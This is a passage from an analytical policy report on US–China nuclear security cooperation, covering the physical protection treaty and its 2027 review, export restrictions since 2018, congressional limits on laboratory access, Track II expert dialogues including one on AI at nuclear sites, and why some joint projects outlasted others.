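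China could have vetoed the resolution, and it used that leverage to change the text. An early draft called on countries to interdict (intercept) illegal shipments, but the sponsors removed the word "interdict" after China objected. The final version calls for cooperative action, consistent with international law, against trafficking.

The underlying dispute was over the Proliferation Security Initiative, which Bush had launched in Poland in May 2003. Its participants promise to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related goods. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, including every permanent member of the Security Council except China.

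The Chinese foreign ministry has said that China shares the aim of preventing proliferation but stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative because its interceptions might go beyond international law. Supporters reply that the Initiative's principles require participants to act within the law. China's concern still had some basis. In December 2002, Spanish and American forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then let it go because they had no legal right to seize the cargo. The Initiative was partly a response to that failure.

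Outside analysts usually add that China did not want to help pressure North Korea or encourage the US Navy to board ships near its coast. These motives are plausible, but the legal objection was probably more than an excuse. In 2009 China voted for Resolution 1874, which called on countries to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo and required the flag state's consent for searches on the high seas. China was more comfortable with inspections when the Security Council, where it has a veto, set the terms.

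China objected much less to cargo inspections than to foreign navies conducting them at sea. It had accepted the Container Security Initiative, under which Chinese officers did the searches in Chinese ports.

### What these agreements gave the bilateral work

The multilateral agreements gave American and Chinese experts a common vocabulary. China issued its rules on guarding nuclear material in 1990, a year after joining the physical protection convention. The rules and the convention use the same thresholds for the most dangerous category of material, Category I, so experts from the two countries could discuss how to protect a Category I store without first agreeing what it was. Resolution 1540 also defined a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

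The multilateral agreements also created duties that do not depend on good relations between Washington and Beijing. The PUNT agreement allowed joint projects but required neither side to protect its own material. Under the Amendment, China must protect its civilian material whether or not Americans are helping. However, the Amendment set no deadline for passing laws and did not take effect until May 2016. It may have encouraged China's Atomic Energy Law, which has fuller provisions on theft and sabotage, but evidently did not speed it up, since the law came nine years later.

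The Amendment also requires each government to name a contact point and to warn the countries concerned if someone steals nuclear material. This duty still binds China and the United States, although their official cooperation has lapsed. The guarantee is modest because the treaty lets a government withhold information if sharing it would endanger its security.

Political cover is harder to document, and the best example is the 2007 workshop in Beijing. The two governments had recently failed to agree on how to describe the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s, yet NNSA and CAEA officials could demonstrate emergency techniques together as part of a programme with dozens of members. China was the host, and nobody needed to present the event as American aid. The Amendment also offers some legal cover, since it says that nothing in the treaty affects transfers of peaceful nuclear technology that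 strengthen physical protection, but it does not override either country's export controls.

None of the agreements provided for verification. The physical protection convention requires governments to send the IAEA their laws and regulations, but not to show that guards and alarms work. The IAEA's security reviews are voluntary. American specialists learned more about Chinese practice by working at CIAE than they could have from any treaty report.

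The agreements did not bring much money either. The conventions have no fund for equipment, and the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund depends on voluntary contributions. Most people Erästö and Herbach interviewed thought the Global Initiative had enough money, but it was paying for workshops and exercises. The two governments had to fund the detectors at Yangshan, the new reactor cores and the Beijing centre themselves.

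### The 2027 review conference

The parties to the Amendment held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, just over a month after the invasion of Ukraine. They still adopted a detailed final document by consensus. The Global Initiative, by contrast, stopped meeting that year. This suggests that it helps to have a treaty that provides for reviews and an organisation, the IAEA, that must convene them. But these do not guarantee agreement. In 2024 ministers at the IAEA's broader nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration, as Neakrase (2026) recounts in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*.

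The IAEA plans to hold the second review conference on the Amendment on 5–9 April 2027. The parties, which numbered 138 by April 2025, are to consider how countries are carrying out the treaty and whether its text is still adequate "in the light of the then prevailing situation". In *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference*, Neakrase (2025) urged them to start preparing in 2025. Preparations for the first conference had begun in late 2018 and included two meetings of experts and a two-part preparatory committee. The parties spent much of that time on procedure, especially on whether non-governmental organisations could attend. Neakrase proposed keeping the 2022 rules so that governments could spend the time on security.

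The parties disagree about how much the review should cover. Some want to limit it to physical protection in the narrow sense of guards and barriers. Neakrase argues that the treaty already covers cyberattacks, drones and the misuse of AI, because it forbids theft and sabotage without listing the methods. On this view, governments need to update their security but not the treaty. Leaving the treaty unchanged is also more practical, since the last amendment took almost 11 years to come into force.

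A third conference is not certain, but a majority of the parties can require one, at intervals of at least five years, so a few opponents could not block it. Neakrase would prefer a permanent schedule, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had since 1995.

American and Chinese experts discussed the review at their unofficial meeting in Beijing in July 2026. According to NTI, they considered how both countries could use it to show their commitment to international nuclear security, and the American experts suggested working together to help other countries prepare. China could also present its new Atomic Energy Law, since the treaty requires parties to report such legislation.

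The experts also discussed strengthening the norm against military attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on a joint statement on this. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Amendment does not govern what armed forces do in an armed conflict.

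## The loss of official cooperation after 2018

The last known official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security took place in Beijing on 17 April 2018. Several events, rather than a single decision, ended the cooperation. The annual talks lapsed, the US government restricted exports of reactor technology, and the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted expert meetings. Congress later limited Chinese citizens' access to American laboratories, but it does not appear to have banned joint work on nuclear security.

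### The last official talks

The April 2018 meeting was the third round of the annual talks that Xi and Obama had agreed on in 2015. Officials had met in Stockholm in February 2016 and in Washington in May 2017, so the talks had outlasted the Obama administration. China sent police and customs officials as well as diplomats and nuclear specialists. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *The Third China-United States Nuclear Security Dialogue* (2018) that the two sides agreed to do more to convert MNSRs, secure radioactive sources and detect radiation, and to make full use of the Beijing centre. The announcement gives no sign that either side expected the talks to end.

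A fourth round of the official talks was due around spring 2019, but there is no public record of one. The pandemic began almost a year later, so it cannot explain this, though it may have prolonged the gap. American and Chinese experts were meeting in Beijing again by January 2024, but the official talks still did not resume.

The PUNT agreement has also ended, according to the Department of Energy. It renewed automatically, so unless the department's listing is wrong, at least one government must have chosen to end it. If the five-year terms ran from the signing in June 1998, the agreement most likely ended in June 2018 or June 2023.

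### The export restrictions of October 2018

On 11 October 2018 the Trump administration restricted civil nuclear exports to China. American companies need the energy secretary's permission, known as a Part 810 authorisation, to share certain unclassified nuclear technology, such as reactor designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately licenses exports of equipment and material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* lists the requests that officials would normally approve or refuse:

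| Export | Normally approved | Normally refused |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Extensions for technology transferred before 2018; new transfers that improve operating safety or support the sale of commercially available items | Technology for small modular and advanced reactors; most other new transfers |
| Equipment | Parts for continuing projects based on the American AP1000 reactor; small or advanced reactors, if China learns only how to install and run them | Parts for Chinese designs that compete with American ones, such as the Hualong One |
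| Nuclear material | New licences and extensions | None, apart from exports to China General Nuclear |

Officials would normally refuse any request involving China General Nuclear (CGN), a large state-owned reactor company. They also ruled out exports of source code and certain manufacturing techniques. In other cases, they could approve a request they would normally refuse if they found a way to contain the risk. Nearly 30 requests were awaiting a decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018), and most existing authorisations were likely to remain unaffected.

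None of these categories concerned guards, port detectors or the accounting of nuclear material. The conversion of Nigeria's reactor also went ahead, and the new Chinese-made fuel arrived less than three weeks after the announcement. But the policy may have made American laboratories more cautious about any project with China. Two senior procurement officials sent the policy the same day to the managers who oversaw Argonne, Los Alamos and Sandia, among others, in *PF 2019-03 U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (Bashista and Hamilton, 2018).

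### Theft and military diversion

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Measures to Prevent China's Illegal Diversion* (2018), Energy Secretary Rick Perry accused China of trying to obtain nuclear technology "outside of established processes". The best public evidence came from a criminal case in which the US government indicted CGN and a naturalised American citizen in 2016 for conspiring to help develop and produce nuclear material in China without permission. Prosecutors said the aim was to help CGN design and make reactor components faster and more cheaply. The man pleaded guilty in January 2017. According to Pan, the Justice Department also said that Chinese hackers had broken into Westinghouse, the American company that designed the AP1000 reactor, while China was negotiating to buy its technology legally.

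American officials also worried about military use, since China might use small reactor designs to improve reactors for disputed islands in the South China Sea, floating power plants or nuclear submarines. A 2015 government assessment had already warned that the AP1000's sealed pumps could be useful in Chinese naval reactors. The published explanations mostly describe these uses as possibilities. They contain stronger evidence that Chinese organisations had obtained technology illegally than that the military had used it.

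The CGN case was only one reason American views changed. A defence law passed in 2015 had given the intelligence agencies a larger role in reviewing nuclear exports to China. The Department of Energy told the Congressional Research Service that the resulting information, together with the case, indicated a risk "beyond what was evident in 2015". The United States also cited direct economic competition as one reason for refusing to export equipment.

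The restrictions ended some legitimate projects. TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, had agreed in 2015 to build its first reactor in China with China National Nuclear Corporation, but had to abandon the plan.

### Plutonium and China's growing arsenal

Washington also feared that China might use civilian facilities to make material for nuclear weapons. Fast reactors, which do not slow down their neutrons, are a particular concern because the neutrons can turn some of the uranium-238 placed around the core into plutonium well suited to weapons. China has been building two large fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-east coast, and describes them as civilian. It has also not told the IAEA how much civilian plutonium it holds since declaring its stock for the end of 2016. This makes diversion harder to rule out, though it does not show that China has diverted any plutonium.

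The concern extended to the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), the Americans' main partner in nuclear security. CIAE had been working with American laboratories on fast reactors since the George W. Bush administration, and in 2014 it offered its experimental fast reactor for joint materials tests. American officials had once treated this as ordinary civilian research. As China's arsenal grew, it became harder to separate the institute's work on securing plutonium from its work on producing it.

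Hecker puts the Chinese arsenal at perhaps 600 warheads in 2026, up from a few hundred, and the US government expects more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 5,200, including those awaiting dismantlement. China says it keeps only the minimum force it needs and would never use nuclear weapons first.

The growth of China's arsenal became an explicit reason for US export controls. In 2018 officials had mainly cited theft and the possible diversion of American technology. In August 2019 the Commerce Department put CGN on its Entity List, the blacklist that later included Nuctech. In August 2023 it tightened its controls on nuclear exports, citing China's military modernisation and nuclear expansion, according to ANS's *Focus on China for new U.S. nuclear export controls*.

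China has used export controls in return, threatening to restrict supplies of rare earths, metals essential to electronics and weapons. Pan points out that China built its export control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help, when both countries wanted to stop nuclear technology from spreading.

### What Congress restricted

Congress began with reporting requirements. The 2015 law obliges the energy secretary to notify several committees at least 14 days before authorising a transfer of nuclear technology to China. The secretary must also report every year on whether China has kept to the conditions of earlier transfers. These rules make approvals slower and politically riskier, but do not forbid transfers.

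A later defence law went further by barring citizens of China and certain other countries from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, starting on 15 April 2025. President Joe Biden signed it on 23 December 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Biden signs '25 NDAA; Tinkers with NNSA authorizing law* (2024). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the ban exempts US permanent residents and people doing certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism work, and that the energy secretary can waive it case by case. A Chinese specialist in guarding nuclear material might therefore still be able to visit Sandia, but someone in Washington would have to take responsibility for the invitation.

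In December 2025 Congress extended the restrictions to other Department of Energy sites. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bill would keep out nationals of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, with limited exceptions. President Donald Trump signed it on 18 December (Salem, 2025, *Trump signs NDAA that authorizes $26B for NNSA, $7B for defense cleanup*).

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the defence bill for fiscal year 2018 barred spending on nuclear security contracts with Russia or assistance to it, unless the energy secretary certified that a nuclear threat there required action. There seems to be no equivalent restriction for China, so the US and China could probably resume talks about guards and reactor fuel without a new law, although they might need a new agreement to replace PUNT.

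The different parts of the relationship therefore ended, or shrank, in different ways:

| Activity | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Annual official talks on nuclear security | No known round after April 2018 | Lapsed |
| PUNT agreement | Expired on an unpublished date | Probably a decision by one or both governments |
| Conversion of MNSRs | None known since Nigeria's in 2018 | Lapsed, with local obstacles in some countries |
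| Exports of new reactor technology | Mostly refused since October 2018 | Government restriction |
| Chinese visits to American weapons laboratories | Barred since April 2025, with exemptions | Law |
| Workshops between Stanford and Chinese weapons analysts | Broke off after nearly ten years | Pandemic |
| Expert dialogue on nuclear security | No meetings in person until January 2024 | Pandemic |

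### The case for restrictions in "Containment Breach"

The House Select Committee on China made the fullest recent case for limiting contact in *Containment Breach*, published with the House intelligence committee on 17 December 2025. The report covers research that the Department of Energy funds or supports. Investigators found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved both the department's support and Chinese institutions. About half involved what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base", and some of those involved CAEP, China's nuclear weapons laboratory.

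The committee accepts that open science is valuable but argues that it depends on trust and reciprocity. In its view, Chinese institutions work under a "state-directed research model" and serve military and economic goals. The national laboratories employed or hosted nearly 2,000 Chinese researchers and contractors in 2025. The committee thinks the danger extends beyond individual spies to "systemic knowledge-transfer pipelines" through which China could absorb American methods and expertise.

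It also accused the Department of Energy of a "trust and forget" approach. The department opened its research security office only in 2023, and did not check whether researchers followed the conditions of their grants. Some department executives had told the committee that Chinese scientists who saw how advanced the laboratories were would go home and persuade their colleagues to give up competing, a view the committee called "stunningly naïve".

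Some of the cases are troubling. One professor at Stanford and its SLAC laboratory also held a post with a CAEP subsidiary. In another case, according to Chinese sources, an American professor's basic research on nitrogen contributed to advances in powerful explosives and nuclear weapons. But the total of 4,350 papers is a poor measure of harm, because a joint paper does not show that China learned anything sensitive. The committee's definition of the defence research base also covers many universities, and a paper can count because its authors acknowledged a large laboratory contract that also pays for maintenance and general services.

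China rejected the findings. Liu Pengyu, an embassy spokesman, accused a few American politicians of "overstretching the concept of national security" to obstruct normal research, Klepper and Tang reported for the Associated Press.

### Hecker's reply

Hecker thinks "Containment Breach" sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report" of 1999. He agrees that the United States should protect technologies in which it still leads. But he argues that China has caught up in many fields, so slowing it down cannot be the main American strategy. He says the United States must "outrun the competition", and that Washington should find a course between government paranoia and the naivety of some American institutions.

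However, Hecker's own history partly supports the committee's worry about "knowledge-transfer pipelines". He writes that Chinese visitors to American laboratories wanted to learn how the institutions worked more than to collect particular secrets. Scientists who returned to China brought back the American practice of testing computer codes against experiments, and CAEP rebuilt itself as a modern research organisation.

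They disagree about what isolation achieves. Hecker points out that CAEP modernised anyway after 1999, while the United States lost one of its few ways to observe the Chinese weapons complex and the chance to improve security there. This is a strong argument against cutting all contact, but it does not show that every research partnership was worthwhile.

The committee has a good case against joint research with CAEP and similar bodies, but a weaker one against nuclear security work, which its main findings do not address. Security work can reveal how Americans protect their own sites, but it contributes little to weapons design. However, both kinds of work involve the same department and many of the same laboratories, so a scandal over one can make officials reluctant to approve the other.

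### Chinese grievances

China also had reasons to reduce contact, which Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, describes in *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of American and Chinese essays. In 2018 China postponed a regular meeting on nuclear policy after the United States sanctioned the Chinese military's equipment department and its head. American visas became harder to get, and several Chinese participants complained of harassment at American airports. Some began to worry about their safety. Li Bin, a nuclear policy specialist at Tsinghua University, adds that American sanctions had also hit organisations that usually took part.

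Some of the obstacles were on the Chinese side. Hecker recalls that the Chinese participants in his workshops faced severe limits on foreign travel from 2013, before the Trump administration, so most of the meetings had to take place in China. Chinese attendance at the nuclear policy meetings also became less senior over time.

Larger disputes lay behind these practical ones. China feared that American missile defences could stop the few missiles it might have left after a first strike, which would make its threat to retaliate less credible. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* records the argument that Washington also damaged trust by leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and a missile treaty with Russia in 2019, and by bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These disputes made cooperation harder to defend politically, even though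 stolen uranium was no less dangerous to either country.

### What unofficial talks can achieve

The postponed meeting was part of a series of Track 1.5 talks, which officials and military officers attended in a private capacity. American and Chinese experts met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Brad Roberts, the review's editor, is a former Pentagon official who took part in most of the meetings and briefly helped organise them. This gave him a stake in judging the talks a success, which he does, but he is frank about their failures.

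The first meetings dealt mostly with definitions and official policies. Once the participants knew each other better, they could discuss disagreements within each country, such as a Chinese debate in 2008 over whether to keep the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Roberts credits the talks with correcting misperceptions, creating a shared vocabulary and training younger specialists. The talks also helped new officials learn the subject quickly.

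The meetings had much less effect on policy. By 2009 the experts had compiled a long list of misperceptions, but leaders showed little interest in resolving them officially. The Chinese experts seemed unanimous that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, meaning ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war and arms races. The Communist Party rejected their advice. Roberts found that the United States did not adapt its policy to what the meetings revealed either.

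The Americans argued that practical cooperation among specialists could gradually improve political relations. The Chinese replied that trust had to start with the leaders, and cited the laboratory exchange of the 1990s as proof that technical work could backfire without that trust. Events after 2018 fit the Chinese view better, since years of successful projects did not protect the official talks once political relations worsened.

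The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that also helped equip the Beijing centre, had spent about $5 million on the series of unofficial talks. It withdrew its support in 2019, partly because fewer senior Chinese officers were attending and partly because Washington had threatened to end the meetings if China kept refusing official talks. By late 2020 the United States had neither an unofficial channel nor an official one.

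The Track 1.5 talks never substituted for official cooperation on nuclear security. Participants discussed the subject during the Obama years but dropped it as a regular topic because so much sensitive official work was under way.

### The nuclear security dialogue since 2018

A separate Track II dialogue on nuclear security, in which experts meet outside official negotiations, began in 2018, the year of the last official round. NTI organises it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and SNSTC. Because SNSTC belongs to CAEA, the discussions probably reach Chinese officials more directly than American ones.

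The experts met in 2022. In January 2024 they met near Beijing, in person for the first time since the pandemic. NTI (2024) reports that they discussed cyberattacks on nuclear sites, China's draft atomic energy law and preparations for the IAEA's nuclear security conference that May.

The next reported meeting took place at the Beijing centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, with artificial intelligence as one of its main subjects. According to Thorpe, the experts considered using AI to test more realistic attacks on nuclear sites and to keep better track of nuclear material, especially in transit. NTI adds that they also discussed using it to detect intruders. A system that learned to ignore animals and blowing leaves could spare guards many false alarms, but it might raise no alarm if it mistook a crawling intruder for an animal.

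Besides this danger of machine error, the participants recognised that attackers could use AI to break into critical systems, and that staff could rely on it so heavily that they stopped exercising their own judgement. The participants agreed that humans must remain involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions. They also wanted countries with growing nuclear programmes to prioritise training in AI safety. These principles are broad, and the published accounts do not specify how a site should apply them, for instance whether a guard must review every alarm that the software dismisses.

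The participants also discussed small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to make cheaper by building standard parts in factories. They thought these reactors would need extra protection that could cancel out much of the saving. Washington had restricted this technology in 2018, but experts could compare rules for guarding the reactors without exchanging designs.

NTI has also held a workshop in Shanghai on the broader risk of nuclear war, with former senior American officials. Such meetings keep specialists in contact and can give governments ideas to take up later, but they cannot approve a reactor conversion or pay for equipment. In July 2026 the experts agreed that the IAEA should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security, but only its member governments can provide them.

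## Why some of the joint work lasted and some did not

The joint projects with lasting results had civilian Chinese partners and left the equipment or buildings with a local owner, usually a Chinese one. Most also had a clear end point. These features helped preserve the results, but most of the cooperation still stopped after 2018 as relations between the two governments worsened.

### The cases side by side

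The entries for secrets and visibility in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | Chinese partner | Who paid | Who owned and ran the result | Secrets exposed | Political visibility | Length of commitment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory exchange, 1995–1999 | Military (CAEP), joined by civilian CIAE | Each side its own share | Little to own beyond one equipped room at CIAE | Potentially serious | Low, then very high in 1999 | Open-ended | Broken off in 1999, never resumed |
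| Radioactive sources for the Olympics, 2006–2008 | Civilian | Both, in unclear shares | Chinese facilities | Few | Moderate | Until the Games | Finished, then extended across China |
| Container Security Initiative, from 2002 | Civilian (customs) | US for its officers, exporters for inspections | US selects containers, host customs inspects them | Cargo details | High at signing, then low | Open-ended | Apparently still running |
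| Radiation detectors at Yangshan, from 2005 | Civilian (customs) | US almost entirely | China Customs | Scanning data, which China withheld | Low | Until handover | Finished and handed over |
| MNSR conversions, 2010–2018 | Civilian (CIAE) | Largely the US, with China, the IAEA and others | Reactor owners | Few | High around summits | One reactor at a time | Three converted, none known since |
| Beijing training centre, from 2010 | Civilian (CAEA and SNSTC) | China for buildings and running costs, US for equipment and advice | China | Few | Very high | Until opening, then loosely defined | Centre open, official American role lapsed |
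| Annual official talks, 2016–2018 | Diplomats, police, customs and nuclear officials | Probably each side its own costs | Nothing to own | Few | Moderate | Open-ended | No known round after April 2018 |

The only project with a military partner was also the only one to end in a public rupture. Most projects with an endpoint reached it, while open-ended ones generally did worse.

Container screening is the exception. It doesn't depend on officials agreeing to meet each year, and Chinese exporters who want quick access to the American market have a daily reason to keep it going. If Shanghai and Shenzhen are still taking part, as seems likely, container screening is the best example of official cooperation that continued through the rivalry.

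### A shared threat

The two governments' stated goal of stopping nuclear terrorism does not explain why some of the work continued and some ended. The two countries were never equally worried. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the record of an expert meeting in October 2014, reports that most Chinese experts had not seen nuclear terrorism as a serious risk to China. Yet construction of the Beijing centre was already under way by then. The official talks stopped in 2018, although the danger of stolen uranium remained.

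A common interest is often too weak to produce joint action. *Little in Common* (Cohen, Treyger and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, rates the prospects for American cooperation with China and Russia on 22 security issues, based on how far each country's stated interests matched American ones and how much it had at stake. China's interests matched on only four issues, and the study still rates the prospects as low on two of them, preventing nuclear arms races and keeping the Arctic demilitarised. It rates both China's stakes and the prospects for cooperation as low on violent extremist groups. The ratings are only analysts' judgements and do not cover nuclear security, but they fit what happened.

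The common interest probably did make the work easier to start. Robert Einhorn, the former State Department official whose letter authorised the laboratory exchange in 1994, points out in *US Nonproliferation Cooperation with Russia and China* (2020) that keeping bomb material from terrorists rarely conflicts with other national priorities. When Washington asked for pressure on Iran or North Korea, China had to consider its ties with those governments. Improving security at a research reactor didn't put any such ties at risk.

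A more careful version of the shared-threat explanation is that the shared interest remained but became less important. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the main US security concern. The last official talks took place that April, which fits this explanation. But the strategy lowered the priority of terrorism and raised that of rivalry with China at the same time, so the timing alone cannot show which change mattered more.

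### Civilian partners

Keeping the work away from weapons laboratories clearly helped in 2004. CIAE and the customs service could start new projects at once, even though the governments could not agree on how to describe the old exchange. *Assessing the Prospects for Great Power Cooperation in the Global Commons* (Cohen, Kepe and colleagues, 2023), a companion RAND volume on subjects such as space and the high seas, likewise found that the limited room for cooperation was mostly in civilian matters.

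But having a civilian partner was not enough to keep the work going after 2018. Every project in the table that lapsed that year was with civilian bodies. China's fast reactors had also made the distinction between civilian and military work less convincing in Washington. After 1999, a civilian partner was close to a requirement for starting work with China, but it gave little protection once Americans began to doubt that the partner was really civilian.

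The requirement is not universal, since the United States helped Russia secure military sites and warheads for about two decades. Russia needed the help badly after the Soviet collapse, and the two countries' weapons scientists worked as equals. China had neither Russia's financial crisis nor its standing, and Hecker's American colleagues always expected China to learn more from the exchange than they would.

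### Leaders' sponsorship and publicity

Presidents could get projects started and finished. Bush and Jiang agreed in principle on container screening in 2002, and Hu and Obama gave the Beijing centre a place in the nuclear summits. The experts at the Stanley Foundation meeting concluded that support from top leaders helps keep projects moving, especially when it comes with deadlines and a named official to oversee progress. The laboratory exchange had a weaker sponsor. Its main supporter at the Department of Energy, Charles Curtis, left in 1997, and when the espionage accusations came two years later, Energy Secretary Richardson could not save it.

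But the leaders' sponsorship lasted only as long as their interest. The annual talks that Xi and Obama had agreed on lapsed under the Trump administration. The summits had ended, so neither Trump nor Xi would have to explain the lapse at another one.

It's less clear whether publicity helps or hurts. One participant at the 2014 meeting suggested that nuclear security work with Russia might do better if it could "fly below the radar" of political leaders, and another replied that this was no longer possible. Of the Chinese cases, Yangshan attracted little political attention and took six years to open, while the Beijing centre attracted a great deal, including hostile press coverage in 2013, and finished on time.

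Thorpe argues that when relations are bad enough, any diplomatic event can turn into a contest, even if its subject is unrelated to the dispute. If so, publicity helps joint work while leaders want a success to announce, but endangers it once they want to look tough. This would explain why the centre benefited from its prominence before 2016 and why the talks had nobody to defend them afterwards, but there are too few cases to test the idea properly.

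### Finished tasks and Chinese ownership

Small tasks with a clear end have the best record in the table. Once specialists had improved the alarms at a Beijing hospital or removed the old core from Ghana's reactor, a later quarrel could not undo the work. This pattern is partly true by definition, because nobody can interrupt a finished task. Whether one task led to the next matters more.

Some projects led to further work. The pilot project on radioactive sources was extended to more sites before the Olympics and led to a national programme afterwards, and the conversion of Ghana's reactor prepared the way for Nigeria's. But the conversions stopped with four reactors left to convert. Dividing the work into small projects limited the damage a break in cooperation could do, but it also made it easy for the governments to stop after each one.

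The best explanation for why the results outlasted the American role is that Chinese agencies ran the equipment afterwards. That seems to have mattered more than who bought it. The United States paid for almost everything at Yangshan and a smaller share in Beijing, but in both places a Chinese agency took over staffing and maintenance.

Chinese ownership did not guarantee good use, however, and gave neither government a reason to keep meeting. If anything, China needed American help less once it had a centre with its own instructors and courses.

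### What China wanted from the work

China had much to learn when the work began. Hecker notes that Chinese specialists attended American courses on nuclear accounting from 1984, and that by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. They went on to build China's system for tracking its civilian nuclear material. Pan reports that many other Chinese safety and security specialists spent months or years in the United States and took American methods home to senior jobs.

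As China caught up, it had less reason to keep sending people. CAEP now has its own graduate school in Beijing, which had 1,266 students in December 2021, partly to avoid relying on scientists trained abroad. But China's progress was gradual, so it cannot explain why talks held each spring for three years suddenly stopped. Hecker also believes that the United States still leads the world in nuclear security, so China had more to learn in this field.

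Trade may have mattered more than training in sustaining cooperation. According to Einhorn, China agreed in the 1990s to give up nuclear cooperation with Iran in exchange for a decision allowing American companies to sell reactors to China. Pan adds that after a Chinese state company sold unauthorised nuclear equipment to Pakistan, Washington demanded stronger export controls before it would permit the trade. When the United States restricted reactor exports in October 2018, it removed one of Beijing's incentives to cooperate.

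No public evidence shows that China dropped the security talks in response. Still, the Americans had tried something similar with Russia, cutting off joint work on nuclear energy and science while hoping Moscow would continue the security work Washington preferred. Several participants at the 2014 meeting doubted this could work. CAEP had made a related complaint ten years earlier, when it asked for basic science and the Americans offered guards and accounting.

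### Benefits to other countries

Some of the work helped third countries, which gave each government a reason to cooperate without seeming to make a concession to the other. Most containers leaving Yangshan were going to countries other than the United States, and Ghana and Nigeria got fresh reactor fuel. These countries and the IAEA also helped organise the work.

The outside partners could not keep the programme going on their own, however. Pakistan, Iran and Syria also stood to benefit, but their reactors are apparently still unconverted. China's own reactor at Shenzhen fits the explanation better, since no foreign government is waiting for it to be converted. Outside benefits probably helped existing projects, such as Nigeria's conversion, survive a bad year, but they did not lead to new ones.

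### How the Russian programme ended

The American programme in Russia was far larger than the one in China and involved much closer personal ties. From the early 1990s the United States paid to dismantle surplus Russian missiles and other delivery systems, eliminate bomb material and improve security at many sites. If close ties between specialists could keep such work going, they should have done so in Russia.

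US–Russian cooperation ended in stages. The Stanley Foundation recounts that the main agreement expired in 2013 and that its narrower replacement left out the Russian defence ministry, so all joint work on protecting warheads stopped. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington imposed sanctions, and Moscow ended key security projects later that year. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, indicated that it would not agree to any new work under the replacement agreement. President Putin stayed away from the 2016 summit, and the US defence law for fiscal year 2017 prohibited American funding for nuclear projects in Russia.

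Crimea was the turning point, but the programme was already shrinking. According to Einhorn, Russians had come to resent looking dependent on American aid and having American monitors at sensitive sites. The two sides also had different ideas about what would happen when the money stopped. One participant in the 2014 meeting said Russians understood "sustainability" as repairs and spare parts at American expense, while Americans meant procedures and trained people that would keep a site secure for good.

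The Americans caused less resentment in China than in Russia. They visited few sensitive sites, and their Chinese partners paid more of the permanent costs. Einhorn thought in 2020 that the lack of resentment had allowed some technical contacts to continue even though senior officials no longer met. The more equal arrangement may also be why China did not openly repudiate the work, as Russia did, and why Congress did not ban funding for it. By 2026, however, official cooperation with both countries had stopped.

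The Russian results also support the distinction between finished and unfinished tasks. The United States bought 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads and had it diluted into reactor fuel, so it no longer exists as weapons material. For a time, the fuel supplied about 10% of American electricity. In a separate 2000 agreement, each country promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, but the deal collapsed before they had done so. The joint work also left behind a Russian security industry, which grew from one state-sponsored company to dozens of small firms.

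Multilateral work lasted longest. In 2016, when their bilateral programme had almost ended, American and Russian diplomats coordinated to bring the amended physical protection convention into force. They also kept running the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism together until 2022. Multilateral work is therefore a useful, though not permanent, fallback when bilateral cooperation breaks down.

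### Whether cooperation simply followed relations

The state of US–China relations could explain most of this history, without any of the projects' features. Einhorn observes that China has tended to help with nonproliferation when relations with Washington were good or improving, and less when it was angry about something else. One of his examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The Cox Report became public the same month, so China had two reasons to break off contact with the laboratories.

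The restart also fits this view. In September 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell called relations with China the best since President Nixon's first visit. Four months later the Department of Energy signed its statement of intent with CAEA.

The joint work that ended in 2018 did so as relations were deteriorating in several areas. That autumn, after the United States approved an arms sale to Taiwan, China refused an American request for a port call in Hong Kong. It then cancelled high-level security talks planned for mid-October, The Diplomat (2018) reported. The American restrictions on nuclear exports also came in October.

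China may also refuse to separate nuclear matters from other issues. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States tries to keep nuclear issues apart from other disputes, while China and Russia treat them as part of the overall competition. China held official arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and later suspended them. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that Chinese officials had seen no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". Arms control is much more sensitive than guarding a laboratory because it concerns China's own arsenal, but the same foreign ministry department has handled both.

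The sceptics are right about the two great breaks, but cooperation did not rise and fall with every quarrel:

- The Tiananmen protests of 1989 delayed a Los Alamos team's visit to the Lop Nur test site by only about a year, according to Hecker.
- The Beijing centre was built and opened during a growing dispute over the South China Sea. Pacific Forum's *Toward a US-China strategic partnership on nonproliferation and nuclear security*, written in 2016, described relations as poor and arguably getting worse, but still saw room for joint work.
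- Nigeria's conversion went ahead despite the disputes of autumn 2018.

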